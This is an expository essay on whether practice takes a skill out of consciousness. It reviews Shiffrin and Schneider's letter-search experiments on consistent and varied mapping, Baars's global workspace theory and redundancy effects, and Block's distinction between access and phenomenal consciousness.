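# Controlled and Automatic Processing: Does Practice Take a Skill Out of Consciousness?

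## Novel and practised skills as evidence about consciousness

A controlled process is a sequence of mental steps that needs attention each time it runs, has a limited capacity, and can be set up or changed quickly. An automatic process is a learned sequence that the right input triggers without active attention, and it is hard to stop or change. The psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider drew the distinction this way in 1977, after experiments in which people searched displays of letters and digits for a target. With enough practice of the right kind, a controlled task can become automatic.

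The psychologist Bernard Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, argued that practice also changes what the learner is conscious of. A beginner is conscious of many details of an action that drop out of consciousness with practice, sometimes after only a few repetitions. Baars took this as a clue to what consciousness is for. If people need consciousness while something is new but not once it is familiar, it presumably helps them deal with novelty. The argument depends on practice taking the details out of consciousness, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

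### A skill early and late in practice

Piano playing shows most of what changes when a skill is practised. William James collected descriptions of it for the chapter on habit in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). A beginner presses a key with the whole hand and forearm, even moving the head, and constantly stops over false notes. A practised player moves little more than the fingers, tires less, and needs only a glance at the score to play a run of notes. Practice also reduces interference between tasks. A beginner on the violin, told to hold a book under the right arm to keep the elbow down, drops it when absorbed in the notes, but never does so later. A trained pianist can play a familiar piece while holding a lively conversation.

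Practice makes an action harder to stop. A practised action tends to start when its usual cue appears, whether or not the person wants it to. For example, people take out their own latchkey at a friend's door. When William James was back in Paris after ten years, he found himself in the street of his old school, became lost in thought, and came to on the stairs of the house many streets away where he had once lived. Practised actions also become harder to describe. James thought few people could say offhand which sock they put on first. He could not say which way his own door swung, though his hand never made a mistake with it.

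These are anecdotes, but some measurements already existed. The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell, in *The Time It Takes to See and Name Objects* (1886), timed people as they read words and letters aloud and named colours and pictures. Naming colours and pictures took over half a second each, about twice as long as reading words and letters. Yet people recognised a single colour slightly sooner than a word, so the delay had to come from finding the name. Cattell explained that readers have joined printed words to their names so often that the process "has become automatic", whereas naming a colour takes a voluntary effort. He also timed himself reading in six languages as fast as he could, and needed 138 thousandths of a second per word in English, 250 in German and 484 in Greek. He remarked that readers do not know they are going more slowly in the foreign language, so people can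 apparently miss a more than threefold difference in their own reading speed.

James argued that in a new action the will must pick out each correct movement from several wrong ones, whereas in a habitual action the sensation of each movement sets off the next, and the mind need only give the command to start. Habit therefore reduces the "conscious attention" that an act takes. James did not conclude that the act becomes unconscious. He thought that faint sensations still accompany it, which people ignore until something goes wrong. He quoted the nineteenth-century German author G. H. Schneider on a woman who knits while she talks. Schneider wrote that, if asked how she manages it, she would hardly say that the knitting goes on by itself, but would say that she feels it in her hands.

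### Attention, control, awareness and report

The everyday word "conscious" covers several of these changes, so separate terms make the evidence easier to interpret. Attention is selecting one content for fuller processing at the expense of others. Capacity is how much of that processing a person can do at one time, which psychologists estimate from how much doing one task impairs performance on another. Voluntary control is the ability to start, stop or change an act by intending to. Awareness, or consciousness, is having an experience of something. Reportability is whether a person can say, at the time or soon after, what they experienced or did.

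A pianist who talks while she plays is attending to the conversation, and the playing leaves her enough capacity to follow it. She still has control, since she can stop if the telephone rings or play more softly if someone asks. She may also be aware of the keys the whole time. If a listener asks her a minute later which finger took the high note, she may be unable to answer, perhaps because she never felt it or perhaps because she felt it and forgot. A player can also lose control while remaining aware, as when her fingers slip into a more familiar piece with the same opening bars and she hears the mistake as it happens. Nor does a correct report have to draw on anything the person experienced while performing the act. A man who works out which sock he puts on first by rehearsing the act in his head may be learning the answer for the first time.

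Awareness and reportability are the hardest pair to separate, because experimenters usually learn about awareness through reports. The philosopher Ned Block's *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (1994) distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to see red or have a pain. A mental content is access-conscious if it is available as a premise in reasoning and for rationally guiding action and speech. Block gave reportability the least weight of these three conditions because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access without language, but he considered it the best practical guide to access consciousness.

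Block's example is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On his reading, the person heard the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. He was more cautious about people who notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops. He thought habituation (the waning of response to a constant stimulus) might have removed their experience of the hum as well as their access to it. A practised skill could resemble either case, and may well be closer to the refrigerator case.

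Block objected that a popular kind of argument in this area slides from an obvious function of access to a far less obvious function of experience. In one example, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described epileptic patients who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on mechanically, reportedly with no consciousness at all. The philosopher John Searle inferred that consciousness contributes flexibility and creativity, since the patients had lost these too. It is easy to make the same slide with ordinary skills. If a pianist cannot name the finger she used, that is fair evidence that the information was not available to her for speech, but weaker evidence that she felt nothing.

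Some researchers would close the gap by redefining the terms. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, treat experience-like content and access as both necessary for consciousness, so a state with only one of them is unconscious. Ian Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction* (2026), replied that nobody can disprove experience without access by stipulating that consciousness requires access. For practised skills Phillips seems to be right, and the new definition would settle little anyway. Mudrik and colleagues require only that a content be capable of some minimal influence on thought or behaviour. The touch of a key that guides the next finger, as in James's chain of movements, might meet that standard but not Block's.

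### Baars's test and the method of contrasts

Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so experimenters need a rule for inferring it. Baars counts people as conscious of an event if they can say immediately afterwards that they were conscious of it and if someone else can check the accuracy of what they say. The check is needed because people sometimes invent memories and intentions in good faith. Accurate performance without a report is not enough, since a person may mentally rotate a figure with great precision while parts of the rotation are unconscious.

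George Sperling's 1960 experiment illustrates the test. Sperling showed people a grid of letters for a fraction of a second. They insisted that they had seen every letter but could name only three or four, so their claim failed the check on accuracy. After the letters had disappeared, Sperling signalled one position at random. People could name the letter that had been there, whichever position he chose, so they must have briefly had access to all of them. This is a problem for studying skills, because conscious access may last only a few hundred milliseconds, less time than it takes to describe a bar of music.

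Baars set the standard high on purpose, preferring to miss some conscious events rather than credit people with experiences they did not have, so meeting it is convincing evidence of consciousness but failing it is hard to interpret. Baars and McGovern (1996), in *Cognitive views of consciousness*, added a matching test for unconscious events. There must be evidence that the event occurred, such as an effect on another task, but people do not claim to be conscious of it and cannot voluntarily report it, act on it or avoid it, even under the best conditions for reporting. By this definition, they class typing, reading and keeping one's balance as "largely unconscious" in their details. They acknowledge that an event people fail to report may have been conscious too briefly or too vaguely to recall, but call such events unconscious for practical purposes. Requiring the best conditions for reporting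 raises a further difficulty for skills, because a pianist who agrees beforehand to watch her fourth finger can probably report on it, but is then no longer playing the way she plays while talking.

With this test, Baars could compare closely matched conscious and unconscious events to ask what consciousness adds. He named this method contrastive analysis, and it follows the logic of an experiment, in which one thing varies and everything else stays the same. For example, the memory of this morning's breakfast while someone is recalling it can be compared with the same memory a minute earlier, and the feel of a chair on first sitting down can be compared with its feel half an hour later. A skill can also be compared early and late in practice.

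Comparing a new skill with a practised one does not fit that logic well, because speed, effort and attention change along with whatever happens to consciousness. Baars saw this problem and used skills to illustrate it. He suggested that automatic skills may be unconscious because the mind stores them in a different, procedural format that is inaccessible to consciousness, an idea he took from the psychologist John Anderson. In that case the comparison would not show the same process with and without consciousness. Baars left this possibility open and relied on the breadth of his evidence. A theory has to explain many contrasts at once, in perception, imagery, memory and action, and a flaw in one contrast need not refute the theory.

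### The global workspace

The theory Baars built on the contrasts holds that the nervous system contains many specialised, unconscious processors, each quick and reliable at one job and of little use for any other. They compete or cooperate to get messages into a global workspace, which has limited capacity and holds one consistent content at a time. The workspace broadcasts that content to all the other processors, and any that can use it respond. Baars compares the workspace to a television station or a blackboard in front of a class. In the basic model, conscious events are those that take place in the workspace.

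This arrangement would explain both the weaknesses and the strengths of conscious work. Such work is slow, prone to error and easy to disrupt, as when someone tries to calculate 9 times 325 divided by 4 by going through every step consciously. A single exchange that every processor has to share would have these weaknesses. But it could also carry almost any content to almost any processor, which a person needs when no existing specialist processor can handle the situation. A beginner at the piano has to connect a mark on the page with a key, a finger and a sound, and has no processor that already does so. Once practice has built one, the workspace is needed for little more than starting the piece and dealing with surprises. Baars supports this with a separate argument that repeated, predictable events of all kinds fade from consciousness.

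Some of his evidence concerns the making of new connections. Michael Dawson and John Furedy played people a tone in background noise and followed it with a moderate electric shock. People normally learn within several trials that the tone signals the shock, and their skin conductivity rises when they hear it. Dawson and Furedy told another group that the task was to detect the tone and that the shock merely marked the start of a new trial. This group received the same tones and shocks in the same order but never acquired the response. It seems that people had to understand how the two events were related, as well as being conscious of both. This is good evidence that consciousness plays a role in learning, but it leaves open whether a connection, once learned, can operate without any awareness.

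The difficulty about experience and access also applies to the workspace theory. Broadcasting a content to processors for reasoning, memory and speech is very close to what Block means by access, and Mudrik and colleagues observe that the later, neuronal version of the theory equates access with experience. Someone who doesn't equate the two can accept that practice removes a skill from the workspace and still ask whether it also removes the skill from experience.

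### Four views of what practice changes

Accounts differ on what practice has done to the pianist who cannot say which finger played the high note. Baars holds that it has removed the details of her playing from consciousness, leaving perhaps the tune and the intention to play. A more cautious view is that practice has changed only how much attention the playing needs and how she controls it, and that these changes alone show nothing about consciousness. Others think practice has replaced the beginner's process with a different one, so the old steps no longer occur, consciously or unconsciously. Still others hold that she is conscious of her playing throughout, like James's knitter, but can afterwards remember or describe little of the experience.

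## The visual search experiments that separated two modes of processing

Most of the evidence for two modes of processing comes from a simple skill, finding a letter or digit in a rapid series of displays. Schneider and Shiffrin published their experiments on it in two parts. In the first, they compared searches that practice transforms with searches that it hardly improves. In the second part of *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (1977), Shiffrin and Schneider summarised those results and followed people as they learned to search and then tried to unlearn what they had learned.

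### The task

On each trial, a person first studied a memory set of one to four characters. A dot then appeared for half a second, followed by 20 displays, called frames, in immediate succession. Each frame had four positions arranged in a square. Between one and four held characters, and random dots filled the rest. The person had to detect any character from the memory set. Half of the trials contained one such character, the target, and half contained none. All other characters were distractors. The experimenters varied how long each frame lasted and the load, which is the number of characters in memory multiplied by the number in each frame. They recorded how often people detected the target (a hit) or reported one that was not there (a false alarm).

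What mattered most was whether characters kept their roles from one trial to the next. Under consistent mapping, targets were never distractors on any trial. A person might always look for digits among consonants. Under varied mapping, all the characters came from one category, and the same character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on another. Shiffrin and Schneider gave these examples, with four characters in memory and two in each frame:

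| Mapping | Trial | Memory set | Distractors | Target shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 1 | 7 4 8 1 | K G J C M | 4 |
| Consistent | 2 | 2 5 8 3 | C H F L D | none |
| Consistent | 3 | 1 7 3 9 | K G F D M | 7 |
| Consistent | 4 | 6 5 8 2 | C M J K D | 8 |
| Varied | 1 | M J D G | C F H K L | D |
| Varied | 2 | C J K H | L G D F M | none |
| Varied | 3 | G M C H | D L F K J | none |
| Varied | 4 | J L K F | C D G H M | L |

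In the varied trials, D is the target on the first trial and a distractor on the next three, so a person who had learned from the first trial to look wherever D appeared would then look in the wrong place. In the consistent trials, any digit that appears is a target, so a habit of looking at digits always helps.

Load had a strong effect under varied mapping and almost none under consistent mapping. Even the hardest consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one. With four characters in memory and two in each frame, people under consistent mapping detected about 92% of targets when each frame lasted only 120 milliseconds, and gave false alarms on about 5% of trials without one. Under varied mapping with the same load, people detected about 60% even when each frame lasted 200 milliseconds, and their false alarm rate was 18%. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that people searching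 as they did under varied mapping would need 600 to 800 milliseconds per frame to do about as well as practised people did under consistent mapping at 120.

Schneider and Shiffrin tested whether searches under varied and consistent mapping differed in kind or only in speed. They put up to two targets in a trial and asked people how many they had seen. Under varied mapping, people detected two identical targets more easily than two different ones, and did worst when the targets came in successive frames. Under consistent mapping, they detected two different targets more easily than two identical ones, and did worst when both appeared in the same frame. If practice had only sped up the search, the same combinations should have remained the hardest.

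### Searching one item at a time

Schneider and Shiffrin explained the varied-mapping results with a serial, self-terminating search. The person compares one character from memory with every character in the frame, then switches to the next character in memory and does the same. The search stops when the person finds a match. Each comparison and each switch takes time.

On the fourth varied trial in the table, for example, the memory set is J, L, K and F. Suppose a frame shows C and L, and the person works through the memory set in order. They compare J with C and then with L, switch to the second letter in memory, and compare L with C and then with L. The search ends after four comparisons and one switch. If the frame shows C and D instead, nothing matches, and the person has to make all eight comparisons and three switches to be sure there is no target. When there is a target and each pairing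 is equally likely to be the match, the search takes four and a half comparisons on average.

Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, reviewed a simpler task in which M. W. Kristofferson showed people one character at a time and asked whether it was in their memory set. Under varied mapping, each additional character in memory added about 36 milliseconds to their response time. At that rate, four comparisons would take 144 milliseconds and eight would take 288, not counting the switches. A person could therefore find the L within a 200-millisecond frame but could not finish checking a frame that had no target. High accuracy took an estimated 600 to 800 milliseconds, however, which suggests that people searched the rapid frames more slowly than this.

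The model also predicts how long people take to answer when they see only one frame. A search that finds nothing has to run to the end, while a successful search stops about halfway on average, so each item added to the load should delay a "no" about twice as much as a "yes". Schneider and Shiffrin found this pattern under varied mapping. Under consistent mapping, the number of characters in the frame had no effect on reaction times, and the number in memory slowed both answers only a little and by about the same amount.

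Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that consistent practice lets people bypass the search. They proposed that each practised target comes to trigger an automatic attention response, which directs attention to the target's position in the frame and to the matching character in memory. The person no longer has to compare every character in memory with every character in the frame, so adding characters has little effect on performance. A controlled step may still follow, such as counting the targets or checking whether one is in a relevant position.

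### Learning a search and having to reverse it

In the first experiments, people under consistent mapping had searched for digits among consonants or consonants among digits, categories they had known since childhood. To see the skill develop without that help, Shiffrin and Schneider trained four new people with consonants only. Two of them searched for letters from the first half of the alphabet (B to L) among letters from the second half (Q to Z), and two did the opposite. Each memory set contained four letters from the target half, and each frame showed two letters for 200 milliseconds.

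At first, people detected only slightly more than half of the targets and gave false alarms on about 12% of trials without one. After 1,500 trials, they were detecting about 90% of targets, and false alarms had dropped to about 3%. In the first 60 trials, people performed much as others had under varied mapping with the same load and frame time, which suggests they began with a serial search. The experimenters then cut the frame time to 120 milliseconds for another 600 trials. By the end, the hit rate was about 82%, not far below the 92% that people had reached with digits and consonants.

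The experimenters then swapped the targets and distractors, told people about the swap, and returned to 200-millisecond frames. Performance fell well below its starting level, which is worse than it should have been if people had simply gone back to searching one item at a time. People took about 2,100 trials to get back to 90% hits, compared with about 900 the first time. Shiffrin and Schneider inferred that the old targets, now distractors, still drew attention and so delayed the search for the new ones.

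All four people said that they had rehearsed the memory set with great effort for about the first 600 trials and then only glanced at it. When the experimenters swapped the letters, people tried various methods and ended up rehearsing again, though less so after a week of practice. These reports fit the change in accuracy, but Shiffrin and Schneider described them inconsistently. In one passage, people "gradually became unaware of rehearsal", and in another they reported that they were no longer rehearsing. A step in the task had dropped out of awareness only if they went on rehearsing without noticing. They more likely stopped, because they no longer needed the memory set. The distractors always came from the other half of the alphabet, so any letter from the target half had to be a target.

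### Targets that people could not ignore

If practised targets draw attention automatically, they should do so even when a person is trying to ignore them. Shiffrin and Schneider first checked that people could ignore ordinary characters. They asked four experienced participants to watch only one diagonal of the square during a search under varied mapping. The participants detected about 80% of targets whether the other diagonal held letters or only dots, compared with 63% when they had to search all four positions. They could therefore limit a controlled search to two positions with almost no interference from letters in the other two.

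The experimenters then placed characters from earlier consistent training on the diagonal that people were ignoring. For example, someone who had spent thousands of trials looking for digits would now look for particular consonants among other consonants, while a digit occasionally appeared on the ignored diagonal. The digit was never a target in this task, but when it appeared in the same frame as the real target, the hit rate fell from 84% to 62%. When it appeared one frame later, 200 milliseconds after the target, the rate was 77%. When it appeared one frame before the target, the rate was 82%, not significantly lower than usual, so people had apparently recovered from the distraction in less than 200 milliseconds.

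This is stronger evidence of automatic processing than speed or accuracy alone. People had been told to ignore the digits, which were in the wrong place and the wrong category. They did not mistake the digits for targets, since the false alarm rate stayed at 4%. The effect also differs from Stroop interference, in which people are slower to name a colour when the coloured item is the name of a different colour. In the Stroop task, the word and the colour call for different spoken answers, so the delay might arise when the person chooses what to say. Here, people had learned the same response to the digits as to the real targets, so a diversion of attention is the most likely cause of the missed targets.

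After training with letters, some people said that the target letters "tended to 'jump out'" when they read outside the laboratory, and one person would not try to read for at least an hour after a session. But Shiffrin and Schneider did not claim that automatic detection is entirely beyond control. They mentioned George Sperling's findings that people have some control over search under consistent mapping, and conceded that "automatic" might be a slightly inaccurate term. In another of their experiments, people also used a practised, consistent search on the relevant diagonal. A practised target on the irrelevant diagonal then lowered performance by only about four percentage points, and only when it was identical to the real target and appeared at the same moment.

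### How consistent practice has to be

Outside the laboratory, the same thing seldom calls for the same response every time, so it matters whether people can develop automatic detection from less consistent practice. Schneider and Arthur Fisk tested this with nine consonants. Each letter was a target equally often, but some letters also appeared as distractors. Schneider and colleagues reported that after an average of 670 trials per letter, people detected more than 80% of the letters that were never distractors and 74% of those that were targets twice as often as distractors. Accuracy was lower still for letters that were targets and distractors equally often. Practice did not improve detection of letters that were distractors at least twice as often as targets. Practice therefore seems to help less as consistency declines.

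Shiffrin and Schneider had already suggested two explanations for why varied practice fails. In the first, a letter that has been a target may start to attract attention. If it is a distractor on the next trial, it draws attention to the wrong place and the person misses the real target, so they learn to suppress the response. Another possibility was that every letter comes to attract attention equally strongly and the effects cancel out. Shiffrin and Schneider preferred the first explanation but had only indirect evidence for it.

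Later experiments narrowed down which part of the task has to be consistent. Fisk and Schneider had people always look for the same letters, but report the target's position on half of the trials and the opposite position on the other half. With enough training, these people detected targets as well as people whose responses never varied, so people can automate one step in a task even when a later step keeps changing. But searching for the same thing repeatedly is not enough to automate detection. When Schneider and Fisk kept the number of targets constant but raised the number of fruitless searches from 2 to 16 per block, hits fell from 71% to 57%. People apparently learn from finding a target, and fruitless searches seem to weaken what they have learned.

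People do not always learn only the particular items they practised with. After Schneider and Fisk trained people to detect words from a category such as colours, new words from the same category gave 92% of the practice benefit in reaction times, and 70% in accuracy when the workload was high. This matters for everyday skills, because few people meet any one item often enough in a consistent role. For example, a ball player practises catching moving balls in general and has never seen most of the throws before.

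### Categories and restructuring

In the first experiments, the targets under consistent mapping were digits and the distractors letters, or the reverse, whereas under varied mapping all the characters were of one kind. People might have done better under consistent mapping simply because digits are easy to tell from letters.

Shiffrin and Schneider tested this by swapping the roles of digits and consonants, so that targets became distractors and distractors became targets, for people who had already done about 20,000 trials. The two categories were as distinct as before. With 60-millisecond frames, people detected both of two targets about 80% of the time before the swap and about 20% afterwards, and they improved very little over 12 blocks of 132 trials. All of them had predicted that the swap would make no difference, and its effect startled them. They evidently did not know how much their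 skill depended on which characters had been the targets. In a separate condition, people who had searched for digits among digits switched to consonants among consonants, or the reverse, and their performance stayed the same.

A category difference still helped. When the experimenters lengthened the frames to 120 milliseconds, people did better in the swapped task than they had under varied mapping with 200-millisecond frames. As in a controlled search, they did worst when two targets came in successive frames, but it no longer mattered whether the targets were identical. Shiffrin and Schneider inferred that people were checking each character for its category instead of comparing it with every item in memory. This kind of search would be more efficient but still controlled.

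In 1985, the psychologist Patricia Cheng made a broader objection in *Restructuring versus Automaticity*. People may improve because they reorganise the steps of a task into a more efficient procedure, rather than because the original steps stop needing attention. People in the letters-only experiment had an obvious way to do this. They could stop comparing letters with the memory set and ask only whether each letter came from the target half of the alphabet. Schneider and Shiffrin replied that learning a category and making a process automatic are separable. Another explanation for the improvement is that people retrieve stored answers from past trials.

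They had some evidence for this from an experiment in their 1977 paper. Four people practised under varied mapping for 24 sessions. In one condition, eight consonants formed two fixed groups of four, and on each trial one group supplied the targets and the other the distractors. In the other condition, the consonants had no fixed groups. People took 20 to 25 sessions to learn the groups well enough to search as well with four letters in memory as with two. The experimenters then made the mapping consistent in both conditions. Within four sessions, accuracy rose above 90% even for the letters that had never formed fixed groups. Automatic detection apparently developed much sooner than people could have learned a new category.

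The comparison is suggestive, but people may learn a group of letters much faster once it always supplies the targets. Shiffrin and Schneider called their inference tentative and accepted that they could not yet rule out a process in which attention goes to the relevant character and the person then compares its category with that of the memory set. The experiment also weakened the evidence from pairs of targets. After the switch to consistent mapping, people did better with identical targets than with different ones when both appeared in the same frame, the opposite of the earlier result. Shiffrin and Schneider had made the letter groups easy to confuse, and they suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that this led people to recheck the first target.

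The distraction experiment is harder to explain by restructuring alone. A person who had merely adopted a better procedure for finding digits should have been able to stop using it when digits no longer mattered, yet the digits kept drawing attention. But people could both restructure a task and automate parts of it. In *Consistency and Restructuring in Learning Cognitive Procedural Sequences*, Carlson and Lundy found that people doing mental arithmetic benefited separately from repeating the same sequence of operations and from repeating the same numbers. When the sequence did not match the structure of the goals, only repeating the numbers improved their final performance.

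### Flat search functions without long training

A search function plots search time against the number of items shown. Shiffrin and Schneider normally took a flat function, in which extra items add no time, as a sign of automatic detection. However, several researchers, including John Jonides and Henry Gleitman, had already found flat or nearly flat functions with little practice when the targets and distractors came from different categories. Shiffrin and Schneider admitted that they could not tell whether the participants in those studies were using automatic detection, a more efficient controlled search, or both. Two later experiments also produced flat functions under consistent mapping, although the mapping stayed consistent for only a single session and participants had no extensive training.

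Everyday experience might account for some of these results, since people have spent years telling digits from letters before they enter a laboratory. Schneider and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why people can notice their own name in a conversation they are not following. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone can measure the earlier practice. In *Schneider and Shiffrin (1977)*, a summary of the first paper, Hambrick (1998) noted that other researchers had argued that people detect simple visual features without training. A search for such a feature can therefore look like a practised one without depending on practice.

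Consistent practice does not always flatten the search function. In one of Kristofferson's experiments, each extra character in memory added 28 milliseconds to response time at the start and still added 19 after 30 days. Fisk and Schneider found a much larger change when people decided whether words belonged to categories held in memory. The time added by each extra category fell from 92 milliseconds to 2. The size of the change evidently depends on the task as well as on the practice.

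Even a flat function may not mean that people process all the items at once. The Psychonomic Society's *"Popout" and the Airbus A380* describes a study by Moran and colleagues, who fitted a serial and a parallel model to data from several classic search tasks. The serial model fitted better in every task, including one where the target pops out and extra items add no time. The slope is therefore poor evidence of how a search works, though this result does not explain why people cannot ignore practised targets.

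Schneider and Chein (2003), in *Controlled and automatic processing*, relied on a wider range of evidence. They listed seven groups of findings that a theory of the two modes must explain, including the contrast between serial and parallel processing and how well performance holds up under stress. For example, when Fisk and Schneider gave people enough alcohol to reach a blood level of 0.1%, detection fell by 2.2% under consistent mapping and by 9.6% under varied mapping. The difference fits the theory that alcohol mainly impairs controlled processing, but alcohol might impair a difficult task more than an easy one even if people used the same process for both.

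## First view: practice removes a skill from consciousness

The search experiments provided little evidence about what people were conscious of. Baars looked for such evidence well beyond skills, collecting cases in which an event repeats until a person can predict it completely and then fades from consciousness. He called these redundancy effects and argued that they occur with sensations, mental images, word meanings and goals as well as practised skills. If he was right, a skill fades from consciousness with practice for much the same reason that people stop noticing the smell of a room.

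### What fades with repetition

People stop noticing a steady smell, the touch of their clothes and, after the first mouthful, much of the taste of their food. An image also fades from sight if it stays still on the retina. Normally the eyes' constant tiny movements prevent this, so a clock does not disappear when someone stares at it. In 1960, the psychologists Pritchard, Heron and Hebb mounted a miniature projector on a contact lens so that the picture moved with the eye, and the picture faded within a few seconds.

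The Russian physiologist Y. N. Sokolov argued against explaining this kind of fading as mere fatigue in the nerves. An animal that hears a new sound turns its eyes and ears towards it, and its heart rate and breathing change. If the sound repeats regularly, this orienting response dies away. Fatigue could explain why the response returns when the sound gets louder, but not why it also returns when the sound gets softer or shorter, or fails to come when it is due. Sokolov concluded that the nervous system keeps a detailed model of the familiar sound and compares each new sound with it. Baars took the model to be an unconscious counterpart of the sound the animal first heard. The response's return is good evidence that the nervous system still registers the repeated sound, but the response is a bodily reaction, and Baars had to assume that awareness fades along with it.

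The evidence is less secure outside the senses. When someone repeats a word over and over, it soon seems meaningless, an effect psychologists call semantic satiation. Baars acknowledged that this might not be an effect on meaning, since the sound repeats too. He suggested testing this with a list, compiled by two computer scientists, of more than 100 ways to word a single sentence about a chess move. If meaning can satiate, hearing all of them should make the idea fade even though the words keep changing. Goals also seem to fade. A graduate student fetching a library book seldom thinks about the degree it is for, but will if the money for the course runs out.

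Baars's main example of a skill was driving. A learner is very conscious of the steering wheel, gear lever and pedals, while an experienced driver is mostly conscious of the road, and on a familiar road may think mostly about other things. The experienced driver's nervous system must still register how hard the foot is pressing, or the car would not keep a steady speed. These are everyday observations rather than measurements. The best experiment Baars had on practice and awareness involved mental imagery.

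### Pani's experiment on mental images

In 1982, the psychologist John Pani asked people to memorise a shape from a series in which neighbours looked alike and distant members looked very different. The shapes were arbitrary, so nobody had learned them before. On each trial, Pani showed two shapes from the series, and people chose the one closer to the shape they had memorised. He could make the choice harder by showing two nearly identical shapes. He also asked people to report on their mental image of the memorised shape.

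As Baars describes the results, people became less conscious of the image as they practised. The decline was already clear over 18 trials, with a correlation of about −0.9 between practice and consciousness of the image. People's choices also became faster and more accurate. When Pani made the choice harder, the image tended to come back.

Baars called this "in many ways a prototype experiment" and returned to it several times. It comes close to the comparison his method of contrastive analysis requires, because the task and the memorised shape stay the same while awareness of the shape changes. People's choices can also be used to check that they still have the information. The image can return, so it has not simply decayed. Baars wanted a similar experiment on inner speech. Some clinicians suspected that depressed people rehearse self-critical thoughts until the thoughts become automatic,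 but he knew of no study that had tested this directly.

The results support Baars's view less firmly than he suggested. A correlation of −0.9 means the decline was regular, but not that it was large or that the image ever disappeared completely. He also inferred that people kept using the same representation unconsciously, because their accuracy did not drop. They may instead have found a shortcut, such as always choosing the rounder of the two shapes. A shortcut would also explain why the image returned on hard trials, where a rough rule no longer works.

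The speed of the change is another reason for caution. An image can fade within 18 trials, but Shiffrin and Schneider's letter searchers took hundreds of trials to develop automatic detection. Losing an image and automating a skill may therefore be separate changes, even if both come with practice.

### Consciousness while uncertainty remains

Baars borrowed the concept of information from communication engineering to explain the redundancy effects. A message carries information if it reduces the receiver's uncertainty about which of several possibilities is true. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely possibilities carries three. A message the receiver could already predict with certainty carries no information and is redundant. Baars gave the example of the word "peace", which was momentous news in 1945 but carried less and less information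 for people in western Europe over the years, although it remained true.

Baars proposed that an event has to be informative to be conscious, meaning that it must still be helping to decide between at least two possibilities. This is necessary but not sufficient, since the content also has to be consistent and reach the global workspace. The proposal improves on the simpler idea that people are conscious of whatever is new. Something that violated every expectation would be too confusing to experience as anything in particular, so people need a stable background of things they take for granted.

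The condition also addresses a problem for theories in which a content becomes conscious once it is active enough in memory. A cyclist can use the skill of cycling at any moment, which suggests that it is highly active, yet the cyclist is not conscious of its details. Baars concluded that activation cannot explain both how available a skill is and whether it is conscious.

On his account, people learn through a cycle of adaptation with three stages. He illustrated it with a photograph of a Dalmatian sniffing the ground in a dappled park, which most people see at first as a scatter of black and white spots. In the context creation stage, they are conscious of the spots but not of a dog. Learning the title, or noticing that some of the spots mark the edges of a path, may give them the background they need to see it. In the informative stage, they see the dog, and each feature helps them determine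 that it is a spotted dog and not something else. In the redundancy stage, they have nothing left to determine, and what they have learned drops out of consciousness and becomes part of the background to later experiences.

A learner driver goes through the same stages. At first, the learner is unsure which of several amounts of force will turn the wheel. Practice narrows the possibilities to one, and the feel of the wheel then becomes part of the background against which the driver experiences the road. Baars regarded the fading of a skill from consciousness as a sign that learning is complete. In everyday life, people seldom take learning that far, because they move on once they understand enough for their purposes.

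### How a content leaves the workspace

The theory also needs a mechanism that keeps informative contents in the workspace and removes redundant ones. Baars proposed that the unconscious processors that receive a broadcast send back signals while they are still adapting to it, and that these signals support the content against its competitors. As each processor adapts, it stops sending them. When the content has too little support left, another takes its place. Baars compared this feedback to television ratings, which show a station how many people are still watching.

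This would explain why people cannot keep their attention on something monotonous for long, however hard they try. The intention to attend gives the content some support, but support from the other processors is disappearing. The idea also links the fading of awareness to what physiologists had observed in single nerve cells, which stop responding to electrical pulses delivered at a constant rate but still respond if the rate changes enough. Baars suggested that a content leaves consciousness when many such local adaptations add up.

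If adaptation removes a skill from consciousness, breaking the routine should bring it back. Baars gave the example of a car whose power steering fails. The wheel becomes hard to turn, and the driver's expectations about it are wrong. Steering becomes conscious again, and the driver finds out that the wheel turns more easily while the car is moving, which did not matter before. Similarly, someone reading an upside-down sentence full of the letters b, d, p and q has to work out consciously which letter is which from the surrounding words, something Baars thought readers normally do without noticing.

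Both examples illustrate how consciousness could help with an unexpected problem, but they are weaker evidence that the earlier activity was unconscious. A stiff wheel gives the driver a sensation that a light one does not, so noticing the stiff wheel does not prove that the driver was unaware of the light one. A stricter comparison would keep the movement and the sensation the same and change only how predictable they were.

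### Repeated events that stay conscious

Baars accepted that a single genuine exception would refute his claim that conscious events must be informative. Many experiences are apparent exceptions, since people go on seeing the same kitchen table and the same faces every day. He thought most of these experiences are not truly repetitive, because the eyes keep moving and people turn to something else before they adapt completely.

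Trained targets seem to be a harder case for this view. After long practice, a face in a crowd or a letter in a display may appear to jump out, so practice has made it more conscious. Baars replied that people have practised the act of finding the target, which does fade from consciousness, but that the target's presence and location are new information each time. This reply fits the search experiments well, since even on the ten-thousandth trial people could not know in advance whether a target would appear.

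He also had a reasonable answer about music. A musician may play the same piece hundreds of times over many years without it fading from consciousness, because the listener's interpretation keeps changing. A piece with several melodic lines can sound different depending on which one the listener follows, and even a single melody creates expectations that a good composer sometimes disappoints.

This answer needs evidence that an interpretation has changed, other than the fact that awareness has persisted, and in one case experimenters have found it. People who listen to a recording of the word "break" repeating for a minute or so begin to hear "rake", "wake" or "ache". Baars explained that the repetition shifts the standard by which they identify the sounds. Experiments by James Lackner and Louis Goldstein supported him. After people hear one of the syllables "ba" and "pa" many times, the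 boundary between the two moves, and people hear more of the borderline sounds as the other syllable. Experimenters can measure this shift without asking whether the original sound has faded.

Baars had more trouble explaining voluntary attention. Anyone can decide to feel the chair they are sitting on, even though the sensation faded long ago and nothing about it has changed. He replied that the decision itself changes the internal context, which makes the sensation informative again. But the person may already be certain how the chair feels. If merely deciding to attend counts as a change of context, the theory can accommodate any sensation that people bring back at will. The same problem arises with skills, because a pianist can usually choose to notice her fingers while playing a piece she knows perfectly.

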